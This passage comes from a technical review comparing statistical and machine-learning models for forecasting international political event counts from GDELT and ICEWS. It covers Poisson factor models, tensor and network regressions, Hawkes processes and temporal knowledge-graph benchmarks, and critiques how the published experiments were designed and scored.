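| GDELT, all but the top 100 | **0.0058** | 0.0084 | 0.0080 |

Among the active countries, the Bayesian model outperformed the older methods in every test, mostly by a wide margin. On the non-zero ICEWS counts among the top 100 countries, least squares was off by 979 events on average, although the average non-zero count in ICEWS is about 4, so its forecasts must have been far too high. This probably happened because the observed counts in these tests were nearly all zeros, and without a prior nothing kept the estimate of a month's activity from becoming far too large.

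In the sparse remainder, least squares had the lowest error in three of the four tests by forecasting almost no events. Outside the top 100 in ICEWS, it gave a value above 0.5 to only about one in three million true zeros. Schein and colleagues think it overfits the sparsity of the training data, and consider the busy block the more interesting part of the tensor.

The experiments did not include a forecast of zero for every entry, which would probably have beaten all three models among the active countries too. The ICEWS tensor holds about six million events, or 27,800 a month, and the block for the top 100 countries has 100 × 100 × 20 = 200,000 entries a month. Even if every event fell inside that block, a forecast of zero would have an average error of at most 0.139 in an average month. The Bayesian model's error was 0.178. For GDELT, the same calculation gives a maximum of 0.60, and the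 model's error was 0.95. The forecast of zero could do worse than the models only if the test months were unusually busy.

For the top 25 countries, the Bayesian model could beat an all-zero forecast only if interactions among those countries made up about 90% of all events in ICEWS and 93% in GDELT. That is unlikely, since entries involving GDELT's fifteen most active countries account for only 30% of its events.

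Absolute error favors predictions of zero, as an earlier section explained, so the model may still be useful. But its large margins are over two unstable methods, so they are good evidence that a gamma prior prevents extreme estimates and only weak evidence that the model predicts the counts well.

### The Tucker model's test

When they evaluated the Tucker model, Schein and colleagues switched to scoring each model by its inverse perplexity. They wanted to penalize poor predictions of non-zero counts heavily without giving much credit for zeros that were easy to predict.

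They built six tensors of monthly counts from each database, five covering one year each from 2004 to 2008 and the sixth covering 1995 to 2000. The last three months were the test period. They again gave the models part of each test month, hiding either the entries involving the fifteen most active countries or all the others.

Schein and colleagues compared the Tucker model with three others. One was the 2015 tensor factorization, which they gave the same number of parameters as the Tucker model. This meant 22 to 25 components, about half as many as in its original tests. Using one component for each of the Tucker model's 7,200 core rates would have made the factorization very slow and prone to overfitting. The other two models place each country in exactly one community.

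On the busy entries, tensor factorization beat the Tucker model in only one of the twelve tests. On the remaining entries, the two scored about the same, and both did better than the single-community models, which sometimes made extremely inaccurate predictions. The researchers attributed the two models' similar scores to the many zeros that were easy to predict.

The test has two weaknesses besides the visible counts. A one-year tensor leaves only nine months for training, and its test period is always October to December. The researchers chose 20 communities, 6 topics and 3 regimes after fitting ICEWS data for 1995 to 2000. Those data include the test months of one of the twelve tensors, but the overlap probably had little effect on the results for the other eleven.

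With three regimes, the model represents each test month with three numbers, which it estimates from the visible entries. A good score therefore means that the activity of the fifteen busiest countries can be predicted well from the rest of the world's activity in the same month. That would help someone reconstruct lost records, but it would not help a forecaster.

### Forecasting the last two steps

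In their 2016 test of the Poisson-gamma dynamical system, Schein and colleagues held out whole time steps, including the last two of each series. They used five matrices of daily GDELT counts, one for each year from 2001 to 2005, and three matrices of three-day ICEWS counts, which together cover 2001 to 2009. They pooled the two directions of each country pair in ICEWS because it has fewer events than GDELT.

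Schein and colleagues compared their model with GP-DPFA and a linear dynamical system. The linear system is so slow with many series that they used only the 1,000 busiest pairs in the main comparison. They think this choice favors the linear system, because a Poisson distribution with a large mean is close to normal. They also tried the linear system with four different numbers of components and reported the best result. The table gives mean absolute errors.

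| Test | PGDS | Linear dynamical system |
|---|---|---|
| GDELT, smoothing | **9.366** ± 2.19 | 10.098 ± 2.39 |
| GDELT, forecasting | **7.002** ± 1.43 | 7.047 ± 1.25 |
| ICEWS, smoothing | **2.867** ± 0.56 | 3.104 ± 0.60 |
| ICEWS, forecasting | **1.788** ± 0.47 | 1.973 ± 0.62 |

The PGDS was 7% to 8% better at smoothing, 9% better at forecasting on ICEWS, and less than 1% better at forecasting on GDELT. GP-DPFA did worse than the PGDS on both forecasts and on ICEWS smoothing, but had the lowest error of the three on GDELT smoothing. With three text collections added, the PGDS had the lowest absolute error in five of ten tests and the lowest relative error in seven. Using all pairs instead of the top 1,000 widened the PGDS's lead over GP-DPFA.

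Schein and colleagues suspect that the PGDS gains most on bursty data. GP-DPFA performed best on both tasks only for the conference papers, where word counts change slowly.

### Does it help to let components interact?

The PGDS differs from GP-DPFA mainly in its transition matrix, which lets one component's activity influence another's. Two later studies suggest that the matrix improves the filling in of missing data more than it improves forecasting.

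In 2018, Guo and colleagues compared both models with their own deep version, using the 1,000 busiest pairs in each database. They hid the whole last time step and a random fifth of the events in every earlier one. They scored rankings instead of counts, with precision defined as the share of the 50 pairs a model ranked as busiest that were among the actual 50 busiest.

| Model | GDELT, earlier steps | GDELT, last step | ICEWS, earlier steps | ICEWS, last step |
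|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP-DPFA | 0.611 | 0.447 | 0.607 | 0.465 |
| PGDS | 0.679 | 0.420 | 0.658 | 0.455 |
| Deep PGDS, three layers | **0.689** | **0.456** | **0.660** | **0.478** |

The PGDS was clearly better than GP-DPFA on the earlier steps and slightly worse on the last one, where the difference for GDELT was 0.027, or between one and two pairs out of fifty. The deep model's lead over GP-DPFA on the last step was even smaller, and in both databases it was within the spread between trials.

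*Poisson-Gamma Dynamical Systems with Time-varying Transition Dynamics* gives the same ordering for errors in predicted counts. Its ICEWS data contain 6,197 series over 365 time steps. The researchers hid the last two steps to test forecasting and a random 10% of the steps to test smoothing, and gave every model 100 components. BGAR in the table is the chain from Filstroff and colleagues that returns to a normal level.

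| Model | Smoothing error | Forecasting error |
|---|---|---|
| GP-DPFA | 0.259 | 0.176 ± 0.005 |
| BGAR | 0.264 | 0.222 ± 0.043 |
| PGDS | 0.215 | 0.185 ± 0.003 |
| Time-varying, simplest version | 0.215 | **0.167** ± 0.009 |
| Time-varying, with mixing of weights | **0.214** | 0.169 ± 0.006 |
| Time-varying, with mixing and hidden counts | 0.215 | 0.169 ± 0.009 |

The PGDS's transition matrix cut the smoothing error by 17% compared with GP-DPFA but raised the forecasting error by 5%. Letting the matrix change over time left the smoothing error unchanged and cut the forecasting error to 5% below GP-DPFA's. This makes sense because only the time-varying model forecasts with a matrix for the most recent part of the period. The more elaborate versions did no better on ICEWS.

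BGAR did worst, perhaps because a forecast of two steps gives its return to a usual level little time to pay off.

*A Poisson-Gamma Dynamic Factor Model with Time-Varying Transition Dynamics*, an earlier account of the model, reports the same ICEWS errors as the 2026 account to the third decimal. But it describes sub-intervals of 30 steps instead of about 61. The time-varying model's errors for earthquake reports and COVID-19 deaths differ between the two accounts. The ICEWS figures in the 2026 table therefore probably come from the earlier runs, and it is unclear which sub-interval length produced the 0.167.

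The main evidence on the other side comes from the information rate. In 2019, Schein and colleagues used it to rescore the 2016 fits, and the PGDS beat GP-DPFA in nearly every test. But the fitted models and hidden days were the same as in 2016, so this was a reanalysis of one experiment. The 2018 and 2026 studies also came from researchers with no stake in which of the two older models did better.

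### Components that switch off

In their 2019 study, Schein and colleagues mainly wanted to compare the PGDS with the Poisson-randomized version, in which a component's activity can be exactly zero. They chose the PGDS because the two models differ in little else. Four of their eight data sets recorded events between countries. Two of these were the collections of matrices from 2016, and two were monthly tensors of 249 senders, 249 receivers and 20 action types, for GDELT from 2003 to 2008 and for ICEWS from 1995 to 2013. The other four data sets contained texts and recordings of monkey neurons.

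Every dynamic model beat the static model in all sixteen tests. The new model beat the PGDS at smoothing on five data sets and tied on three, but the PGDS beat it at forecasting on four and tied on the other four.

The researchers do not explain the reversal, but noise is one possible cause. The expected activity at the next step is the same in both models, but at the same settings the hidden counts double its variance. Later data limit this noise when a model fills a gap, but forecasts have no later data to do this, so a model that lets components switch off by chance may give too little probability to a steady relationship continuing.

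Huang, Yang and Koeppl (2024), in *Negative-Binomial Randomized Gamma Markov Processes for Heterogeneous Overdispersed Count Time Series*, drew the hidden counts from a negative binomial distribution instead of a Poisson, which can raise the variance to three times that of the PGDS. A new parameter can also make the expected total activity shrink at each step, which the PGDS does not allow and which matters more for forecasting. They report lower absolute and relative errors than GP-DPFA, the PGDS and the 2019 model. Their model changes both the variance and the total, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

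### Different data under the same name

The studies all name ICEWS as their source, but they took very different counts from it.

| Test | Years | Time step | Series or tensor | Test period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor factorization, 2015 | 1995–2012 | Month | 249 × 249 × 20 tensor | Random fifth of months, partly visible |
| Tucker model, 2016 | 2004–2008 singly, 1995–2000 | Month | 249 × 249 × 20 tensor | Last three months, partly visible |
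| PGDS, 2016 | 2001–2009 in three parts | Three days | About 3,000 undirected pairs, main results for 1,000 | Last two steps |
| Randomized model, 2019 | The 2016 matrices, and 1995–2013 | Three days, month | The 2016 pairs, 249 × 249 × 20 tensor | Last two steps |
| Negative binomial version, 2024 | One period of 365 days | Day | 1,200 pairs | Imputation and forecasts |
| Time-varying model, 2024 and 2026 | Includes 2003 | Not stated | 6,197 series | Last two steps |

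The PGDS's forecasting error on data labeled ICEWS was 1.788 in 2016 and 0.185 in 2026. The error fell because the later data include thousands of country pairs with few or no interactions, each of which adds a near-zero error to the average.

Quiet pairs explain only part of the drop. In 2016 the errors on 1,000 pairs totaled about 1,788 events per step, while in 2026 the errors on 6,197 series totaled about 1,146 (0.185 × 6,197). Adding pairs can only increase the total, so the counts must also have been smaller in the later data.

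Daily steps would explain this, since a day's count is about a third of a three-day count. Huang and colleagues describe their ICEWS data as 6,000 pairs over 365 days, and Yang also worked on the time-varying model, so the two studies may have started from nearly the same file. Huang and colleagues then removed 4,800 pairs whose counts were zero more than 99% of the time, meaning they had at most three active days in the year. If the 6,197 series are similar, about four fifths of them are almost all zeros.

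Comparing errors across papers could even lead to a wrong ranking of the models. GP-DPFA's error of 0.176 in 2026 is about a tenth of the PGDS's 1.788 in 2016, but the two models' errors on the same 2026 data differ by 5%.

Researchers have begun to reuse some data sets. *Near-Universal Multiplicative Updates for Nonnegative Einsum Factorization* (2026) uses a monthly ICEWS tensor for 1995 to 2013 with the same dimensions as the 2019 one, and reports that factorizations designed for a particular data set fit better than standard ones. A model that fits a series better can still forecast it worse, as the PGDS shows. But researchers who use the same tensor can compare new scores with published ones, provided that they also hold out the same months.

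### What two time steps can show

Researchers usually repeat a test with different sets of hidden time steps, called masks, and report the spread of the scores. The 2016 study used four masks for each matrix, and the 2019 study used three for each tensor. The masks differed only in the steps hidden for smoothing. The last two steps were always hidden for forecasting, so four masks gave four forecasts of the same two days.

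The number of independent forecasting tests is therefore small. The 2016 experiments had five for GDELT and three for ICEWS. The 2019 experiments had one for each monthly tensor, covering November and December 2008 for GDELT and the same months of 2013 for ICEWS. The ICEWS errors from 2024 and 2026 also come from a single pair of steps. The spread of ±0.009 around the time-varying model's 0.167 can reflect randomness in the fitting and in the choice of smoothing steps, but not how much the scores would vary between periods.

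The 2016 spreads have the opposite problem. The spread of ±1.43 around the PGDS's GDELT error includes differences between quiet and busy years, which affect every model alike. Comparing the models within each year would be more informative. Even then, if two models were equally good, one would beat the other in all three ICEWS periods a quarter of the time.

On GDELT, the PGDS's error was 0.045 lower per pair than the linear dynamical system's, or 45 events a day across 1,000 pairs, out of a total error of about 7,000. The time-varying model's lead over GP-DPFA was 0.009 per series, or about 56 events per step worldwide, which is as many records as one widely reported summit could produce.

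A two-step horizon also hides the biggest differences between the models, such as whether total activity can fall after a war. None of these tests shows which model would forecast better six months ahead.

More forecast dates would take more computing time, but not a prohibitive amount. Guo and colleagues report that their standard sampler took 3.5 hours on five years of daily GDELT counts, and that a faster one settled in about 1,000 seconds. Refitting the model from 50 different dates on a single machine would take about a week with the standard sampler and 14 hours with the faster one.

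### The missing baseline

None of the main results from 2015, 2016, 2018, 2019 or 2026 includes a forecast that repeats the last observed value. The competing models are other factor models, the linear dynamical system and, in the 2018 study, neural networks and a Gaussian process model. In extra experiments in the 2016 supplement, Schein and colleagues compare the PGDS with GP-DPFA on all pairs. The only simple baseline in the 2019 study is the constant rate discussed earlier.

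The burstiness score in the 2016 paper nevertheless measures the last-value rule indirectly. Over a whole series, forecasting zero has an average absolute error equal to the pair's mean count, and repeating the last value has an average absolute error equal to the average absolute change between steps. The score is the second error divided by the first. It is 1.27 for GDELT and 1.10 for ICEWS, so for the average pair, repeating the last value had a 27% larger error than forecasting zero in GDELT and a 10% larger error in ICEWS.

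These averages weight quiet and busy pairs equally, but absolute error depends mostly on busy pairs, for which the last value is a much better predictor. The scores therefore can't show whether the PGDS would beat the last-value rule on the 1,000 busiest pairs.

GP-DPFA is the closest model in these tests to a simple persistence forecast, because it carries each component's latest level forward, multiplied by a constant. It beat the PGDS on the last step in both 2018 and 2026. This suggests that persistence is a strong competitor over one or two steps, and that a last-value or recent-average forecast might come close to the best model in the tables.

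Each matrix in the 2016 ICEWS data held 1.3 to 1.5 million events over 365 steps. If the 1,000 busiest pairs accounted for all of them, a forecast of zero would have an average error of roughly 3.8. The PGDS's smoothing error of 2.867 is about a quarter lower, but its real advantage must be smaller because the other 2,000 pairs had some of the events.

The 2026 errors may be closer still to those of a forecast of zero. The strongest components in that study correspond to the Iraq war, with a peak around March 2003, and the Six-Party Talks, which began that August. If the 365 steps are the days of 2003, and ICEWS recorded about a third of the 2001–2003 total in that year, the 6,197 series would hold roughly 470,000 events in 2.26 million entries, an average count of about 0.2. Forecasting zero everywhere would then have a smoothing error of about 0.2, compared with 0.214 for the best model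 in the table. This estimate depends on a guess about the dates, which could easily be checked by adding a row for the zero forecast to the table.

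## Regression, autoregressive and point-process models tested on the same data

Poisson factor models connect one month to the next through hidden components. A forecaster can instead predict each count directly from earlier counts, as in an ordinary regression. With 25 countries, however, a table of who acted toward whom has 625 entries. If every entry depends on every entry of last week's table, the model has 625 × 625 = 390,625 coefficients, far too many to estimate from ten years of weekly data.

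### Predicting this week's table from last week's

Hoff (2014), in *Multilinear Tensor Regression for Longitudinal Relational Data*, cuts the 390,625 coefficients to 1,250. The expected value for sender $i$ and receiver $j$ is

$$E[y_{ij,t}] = \sum_{i'}\sum_{j'} a_{ii'}\, b_{jj'}\, y_{i'j',t-1}.$$

The number $a_{ii'}$ measures how closely country $i$'s actions follow what country $i'$ did the week before. The number $b_{jj'}$ measures how closely actions toward $j$ follow earlier actions toward $j'$. The model multiplies the two, so an event between $i'$ and $j'$ affects the prediction for $i$ and $j$ only if both numbers are well above zero. If two countries are allies and their opponents are also allies, hostility between one country and its opponent can predict hostility between the other country and its opponent.

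Take the three invented countries, in the order Arvia, Belmar, Corda, with these influence matrices:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.6 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 0 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The 0.3 in $A$ means that Corda tends to do what Arvia did. The 0.4 in $B$ means that other countries tend to treat Corda as they treated Arvia. Hoff's model uses standardized values, so 0 is a pair's usual level and 2 is far above it.

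| Sender → receiver | Last week | Forecast | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arvia → Belmar | 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 × 1 × 2 |
| Belmar → Arvia | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 × 1 × 1 |
| Corda → Belmar | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 × 1 × 2 |
| Belmar → Corda | 0 | 0.24 | 0.6 × 0.4 × 1 |
| Arvia → Corda | 0 | 0 | |
| Corda → Arvia | 0 | 0 | |

Corda took no part in last week's quarrel, but the model forecasts that it will side with Arvia and that Belmar will become hostile to Corda too.

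The two matrices describe retaliation poorly, because Belmar can answer Arvia's hostility only if $a_{\text{Belmar},\text{Arvia}}$ is positive, and then Belmar also copies Arvia's behavior toward Corda. Hoff therefore adds last week's table, with senders and receivers swapped, as a second set of predictors. If the swapped table counts half as much as the original, the forecast for Belmar toward Arvia rises from 0.6 to 0.6 × (1 + 0.5 × 2) = 1.2.

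The model is simple to fit because finding $A$ with $B$ held fixed is an ordinary least-squares problem, as is finding $B$ with $A$ held fixed. The computer alternates between the two until the estimates settle. The survey *Tensor Regression* (2023) notes that the method requires the predictor and the outcome to have the same number of indices. A list with one GDP figure per country therefore can't be used directly.

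### Hoff's test on ICEWS

Hoff used weekly ICEWS counts of four broad groups of actions among the 25 most active countries from 2004 to mid-2014, a span of 543 weeks. He replaced each count with a value based on its rank within its own series, so that every series roughly follows a standard normal distribution. This reduces the influence of bursts but discards their size. The busiest week in a series gets a value of about 3 whether it had 12 events or 1,200.

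In each of ten trials, the model was trained on 488 randomly drawn weeks and tested on the other 55. The score is the share of variance in the test weeks that the model explains, relative to forecasting each pair's average.

The first comparison used only verbal cooperation. The model with multiplied influences explained 12.3% of the variance, and a model that adds $a$ and $b$ instead explained 4.5%. Giving every pair its own influence coefficients raised the fit to the training data to 26.5%, but the model then had so many coefficients that it was fitting noise, and it scored −2.4% on the test weeks, which is worse than forecasting the average.

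The next table gives the average share of variance explained for all four groups.

| Model | Material conflict | Material cooperation | Verbal conflict | Verbal cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate matrices for each group | 7.9% | 2.9% | 7.8% | 12.3% |
| Shared matrices, groups predict one another | 8.9% | 3.6% | 9.5% | 12.5% |
| Also reciprocity, shared partners and the previous month | **11.0%** | **4.5%** | **11.5%** | **13.6%** |

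Explaining 13.6% of the variance reduces the typical error by about 7%. For material cooperation, the reduction is about 2%.

Much of this gain probably comes from persistence rather than influence between pairs. The diagonal entries of the sender matrix, which carry a country's own past behavior forward, were about 35 times larger on average than the others. If a pair's weekly values had a correlation of 0.35 with the previous week's, its last value alone would explain 12.3% of the variance. Hoff didn't test predictions based only on a pair's last value. The additive model is a weak substitute, because it can't use that value without also using everything else the sender did that week.

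The largest off-diagonal entries connect neighbors or allies, such as Britain following Germany, Turkey following Iran, and Iran following Syria. This is some evidence of real links between pairs, since pure noise would not produce such a pattern, although several weeks of heavy press coverage of one region might. Reciprocity was strongest for verbal cooperation, where the other side's last action counted about half as much as a country's own. Hoff attributes the absence of reciprocity in material cooperation to aid flowing from rich countries to poor ones.

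Hoff chose the test weeks at random, so the test measures smoothing rather than forecasting. The ranks also use data from the whole period from 2004 to 2014, so a forecaster in 2005 could not have known whether 20 events in a week would rank high.

### Explaining influence with alliances and trade

Minhas and Hoff (2025), in *Decomposing Network Influence*, return to the counts themselves. Each count follows a Poisson distribution, and the logarithm of its mean is

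$$\log \mu_{ijt} = \theta^\top z_{ijt} + \sum_{i'}\sum_{j'} a_{ii't}\, b_{jj't}\, \log(y_{i'j',t-1} + 1).$$

The first term holds ordinary explanatory variables for the pair, such as distance. The second applies Hoff's influence term to last month's counts, which makes the model a network autoregression for counts. Suppose Arvia attacked Belmar 12 times last month, and the product of the two influences linking those attacks to Corda's attacks on Belmar is 0.2. The logarithm of Corda's expected count then rises by 0.2 × log 13 = 0.51, which multiplies the expected count by 1.67.

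Unlike the earlier model, social influence regression calculates the influences from data about the countries instead of estimating each one separately. Each $a_{ii't}$ is a weighted sum of the two countries' distance, alliance, trade and verbal cooperation, and each $b_{jj't}$ is another such sum. The model has only 17 coefficients, one of them fixed, however many countries it covers.

Minhas and Hoff modeled monthly ICEWS counts of material conflict from 2005 to 2012. Countries tended to direct conflict at the targets of their allies and of countries with which they exchanged cooperative statements, but not at the targets of their trading partners. Pairs of democracies had about 41% less expected conflict than other pairs.

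The alliance result fits standard theories of how wars spread. It may also be partly due to the years studied, when American allies fought alongside the United States in Afghanistan and Iraq and a single news story could name several of them.

The forecasting comparison tested the influence model against two Poisson models. One was a regression with similar variables but no influence term, and the other was a boosted model, which adds up many small decision trees. The first test held out five random months at a time and was repeated ten times. The second held out the last two, three, four or five periods of the data. Forecasts were scored by squared error and by four measures of the whole predicted distribution, including the log score. The influence model scored best in both tests, and the plain regression did worst in the random-month test.

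This is better evidence than most of the factor-model tests offer, because one test held out only the end of the series and the scores suit counts. But the end of the series is again a single stretch of time, and several details are unclear. Minhas and Hoff at one point describe the longest test as five years, which would leave only three of the eight years for training, but five periods of monthly data would be five months. The supplement, *Decomposing Network Dynamics*, states that lagged counts can be either observed values or the model's own earlier forecasts, but doesn't specify which were used for the scores. If observed values were used, every forecast was for one month ahead.

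All three models also assume that counts follow a Poisson distribution, so their ranking shows only which one modeled the mean best. A negative binomial version of the plain regression might have had a better log score than all three.

### Autoregressions for a few series

Political scientists built autoregressive models of event counts before GDELT and ICEWS were public. *A Linear Poisson Autoregressive Model* (Brandt and Williams, 2001) presents one for a single series that returns to a usual level. With one lag, its forecast is a weighted average of last month's count and the usual level. The gamma chain of Filstroff and colleagues forecasts a component's activity in the same way.

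Brandt and Sandler (2012), in *A Bayesian Poisson Vector Autoregression Model*, extend the idea to several series, so that each count depends on its own past and that of the others. The model places no restrictions on how the counts are correlated within a month, so talks can be unusually rare when fighting is unusually heavy, whereas the shared gamma draws in a Poisson factor model can only move counts up or down together. They also calculate impulse responses, which trace how a sudden rise in one series changes the expected counts of all the others over the following months.

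The 25 countries in Hoff's data form 600 directed pairs, so a full vector autoregression would need 360,000 lag coefficients and 180,300 variances and covariances. The method suits a study of one rivalry with a handful of series, but it could not be run on the whole ICEWS tensor.

### Modeling the moment of each event

A monthly count of 12 doesn't show whether the events came in one weekend or were spread over four weeks. Point processes keep that information by modeling the moment of each event. They describe a rate $\lambda(t)$, the expected number of events per day at time $t$ given everything that has happened so far. In a Hawkes process, each event raises the rate of later ones, and the effect fades:

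$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t_n < t} \alpha\, e^{-\beta (t - t_n)}.$$

Suppose Arvia threatens Belmar at a base rate $\mu$ of 0.1 a day, each threat adds $\alpha = 0.3$ to the rate, and that increase decays exponentially at a rate $\beta$ of 0.5 a day. After threats on days 0, 1 and 2, the rate on day 3 is 0.46, more than four times the base. If no more threats follow, the rate falls back to 0.10 by day 13.

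Each threat directly triggers $\alpha/\beta = 0.6$ further threats on average, and 1.5 in total, including those triggered indirectly. Over long periods, the variance-to-mean ratio of the counts is $1/(1-0.6)^2 = 6.25$, so the process produces bursts without hidden components. Duplicate reports produce similar bursts, and a Hawkes process fitted to GDELT would treat them as escalation.

In a mutually exciting process, one country's threats can raise the rate of another's. Yang and Koeppl, in *The Hawkes Edge Partition Model for Continuous-time Event-based Temporal Networks*, use such processes to model reciprocated interactions while also looking for hidden communities. A standard Hawkes process can't represent events that lower the rate of others, as a ceasefire might. *Self-Modulating Nonparametric Event-Tensor Factorization* lets one kind of interaction either excite or inhibit another.

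Relational event models instead predict which event comes next. Every possible ordered pair gets a weight $e^{\theta^\top s_{ij}}$, where $s_{ij}$ lists facts about the pair and its history, and the probability that the next event goes from $i$ to $j$ is that pair's weight divided by the sum of all the weights. For example, if Arvia has just acted toward Belmar, and the coefficients are 1 for repeating the last action and 1.5 for replying to it, then a reply from Belmar is $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ times as likely as a repeat by Arvia if the two pairs are otherwise alike.

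| Next event | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Belmar → Arvia | 4.48 | 40% |
| Arvia → Belmar | 2.72 | 24% |
| Each of the other four pairs | 1 | 9% |

Alliances and trade can enter $s_{ij}$ as covariates, as in any regression. The sum in the denominator takes the most computation. With 249 countries and 20 action types, it covers 1.2 million possible events, and it changes after each of the six million events that ICEWS recorded from 1995 to 2012. Researchers can reduce the computation by using only a sample of the events that didn't happen.

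Hawkes processes have a similar problem, since there are 3.8 billion possible excitation effects among 61,752 directed pairs. Schein and colleagues argue that autoregressive models, including Hawkes processes, are often impractical for count tensors, partly because of the size of the data.

Xu, Luo and Carin (2018), in *Online Continuous-Time Tensor Factorization Based on Pairwise Interactive Point Processes*, combine tensor factorization with point processes. They treat each event as a point in a tensor, with a time and a list of features, and use factors to describe how events influence one another. They report better results than existing methods on real data, which included GDELT according to the GDELT Project. Comparing their method with the count models would require simulating events from it, adding them up by day or month, and scoring the totals on the same held-out periods.

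### What adding up events discards

If events arrive independently at a constant rate within a month, their exact times add no information about that rate beyond the monthly count. Some models of single events can also be rewritten as models of counts. For example, Schein and colleagues show that a 2010 model by DuBois and Smyth, which sorts single events into hidden classes, is equivalent to a factorization of counts.

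Adding events into monthly totals loses information when their order or clustering matters. The February totals for Arvia and Belmar don't show which side acted first. They also don't show whether the fighting had stopped by the end of the month, which would change a forecast for March.

ICEWS records the date of each event but not the time of day, so the order of the roughly 900 events it recorded on an average day from 1995 to 2012 is unknown. GDELT's 15-minute updates show when articles appeared, not when the events happened. A point process fitted to either database therefore has little more information about timing than a model of daily counts. Its remaining advantage is that an event's influence can fade smoothly over days or weeks, whereas in the factor models past events affect the present only through the previous step.

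### Compared with factor models

The next table compares how many values each method needs to describe the countries and what a researcher can learn from those values. The factor model has 50 components, as in the 2015 tests.

| | Hoff's tensor regression | Social influence regression | Poisson factor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values for 25 countries | 1,250 | 17 | 2,500 |
| Values for 249 countries | 124,002 | 17 | 24,900 |
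| Outside variables such as trade | Not in the ICEWS test | Central to the model | Not in the tested versions |
| Zero counts | Included in every step | Included in every step | Almost free |
| What the estimates describe | Which countries follow which | Why countries follow one another | Groups of countries and when they were active |

Hoff's regression is practical for a few dozen countries, but he warns that very sparse data might not contain enough information for stable estimates, even in this reduced form.

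Social influence regression could cover far more data, even though it has to process the zeros. One action type for 249 countries over 96 months gives 5.9 million rows, which is manageable for a regression with so few coefficients. Processing the zeros becomes a serious computational burden when a model has thousands of parameters.

Variables from outside the event data, such as trade and alliances, make the estimates easier to relate to political theory, but they also make the model depend on other data sets. Minhas and Hoff ended their sample in 2012 because some of these variables stopped there, although ICEWS ran to 2016 at the time. A forecaster who needs next month's counts would first have to estimate this year's trade and alliances, whereas a factor model uses only the event data.

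The sparse temporal fusion transformer of 2025 and the Bayesian deep count regression of 2026 are neural networks that forecast GDELT counts by place. Their errors are therefore weak evidence of whether a neural network would beat Hoff's regression or a factor model on counts for pairs of countries.

None of the studies here tested a regression and a Poisson factor model on the same held-out counts. Schein and colleagues cite Hoff's work in their 2016 Tucker paper but compared their model only with other Poisson factorizations, and Minhas and Hoff compared theirs only with a plain regression and a boosted model. The published scores can't be compared either, because Hoff's are shares of variance in ranked data and the factor models' are mostly errors in raw counts. Weekly counts for Hoff's 25 countries would be a fair test, since every method in the table can handle data of that size.

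## Tests that use the same events but do not score counts

Machine-learning researchers more often use GDELT and ICEWS for a test that ignores how many events occurred. They treat an event as a fact that either holds on a given date or doesn't, and ask a model questions such as "Arvia threatens whom on 3 March?" The model ranks every possible receiver, and its score depends on how high it places the right one.

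### Events as facts

A knowledge graph is a set of facts that each link two named things by a relation. A temporal knowledge graph adds a date to each fact, so each fact holds the same four items as a dyadic event. Most studies of these graphs use the same four extracts from GDELT and ICEWS. *Comparing Apples and Oranges?* (Gastinger, Sztyler and colleagues, 2023) lists the sizes of the extracts, and *History Repeats Itself* (Gastinger, Meilicke and colleagues, 2024) measures how many test facts had already occurred at an earlier time step.

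| Extract | Time step | Actors | Action types | Training facts | Test facts | Test facts that had occurred before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICEWS14 | Day | About 7,000 | 230 | 74,845 | 7,371 | 52.4% |
| ICEWS18 | Day | 23,033 | 256 | 373,018 | 49,545 | 50.4% |
| ICEWS05-15 | Day | 10,094 | 251 | 368,868 | 46,159 | Not measured |
| GDELT | 15 minutes | 7,691 | 240 | 1,734,399 | 305,241 | 64.9% |

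The actors include people and organizations as well as countries, and the actions are CAMEO's detailed codes instead of its twenty classes. The numbers in the dataset names are years, so the ICEWS14 test set, which is its last 31 days, covers December 2014.

The GDELT extract covers only 31 days, with 24 for training, three for choosing settings and four for testing. Its 15-minute steps are presumably based on when GDELT processed the news, so a model that forecasts one step ahead is predicting what GDELT will add in the next 15 minutes.

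### Ranking the receivers

Suppose Arvia consulted both Belmar and Dorland on 3 March, and a model gives these scores to the possible answers to "Arvia consults whom?"

| Candidate | Model's score | Did Arvia consult it on 3 March? |
|---|---|---|
| Belmar | 0.9 | Yes |
| Corda | 0.7 | No, but it did in January |
| Dorland | 0.4 | Yes |
| Estmark | 0.1 | No |

Each correct answer counts as a separate test fact with its own rank. Belmar ranks first. Dorland comes third, but because Belmar is also correct, researchers usually remove it before computing Dorland's rank. This step, called the time-aware filter, moves Dorland up to rank 2.

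The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) over $N$ test facts is

$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\text{rank}_n}.$$

Here the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is (1 + 1/2)/2 = 0.75, which papers usually write as 75. Hits at $k$ is the share of test facts with a rank of $k$ or better, so hits at 1 is 50% and hits at 3 is 100%. Changes near the top of the list affect the MRR most. Moving the right answer from second place to first adds 0.5 to its reciprocal rank, while moving it from twentieth to tenth adds only 0.05. Most studies also hide the sender and ask, for example, who consults Belmar.

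### What a ranking loses and gains

A day with forty clashes between Arvia and Belmar produces the same fact as a day with one, so a model that predicted an escalation from one clash a day to forty would get no credit for it. The cleaned GDELT records in *MIRAI*, the test for AI agents mentioned earlier, contain 991,759 events but only 59,161 different facts, or about 17 events per fact.

A ranking test also doesn't measure how well a model predicts whether an event will happen at all, which is the part of forecasting that matters most for early warning. The question "Arvia fights whom on 3 March?" already reveals that Arvia will fight someone that day. No question covers a day on which Arvia fought nobody, so a model can't lose points for a false alarm.

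*TKGB* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether models can tell actors that were active in a period from those that had often been active before but were now quiet. Most models did little better than chance. The exception was CognTKE, which follows chains of recent events.

On the other hand, turning records into facts removes most duplicates, because it works like the One-A-Day filter described earlier. It doesn't remove false records, and a fact based on one false record counts as much as a fact based on forty true ones. Empty entries also no longer dominate the score, because every question has at least one right answer, so a model can't do well by forecasting nothing.

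The biggest advantage of these tests is that researchers can compare many models on the same one. The 2024 study by Gastinger and colleagues compares 11 published models in one table, whereas papers on Poisson factor models have mostly compared them with a few closely related models, on data that changed from paper to paper.

### Settings that changed the winner

Sharing the extracts did not at first make the scores comparable. In 2023, Gastinger and colleagues checked the settings used for nine models and found that no two had been evaluated the same way.

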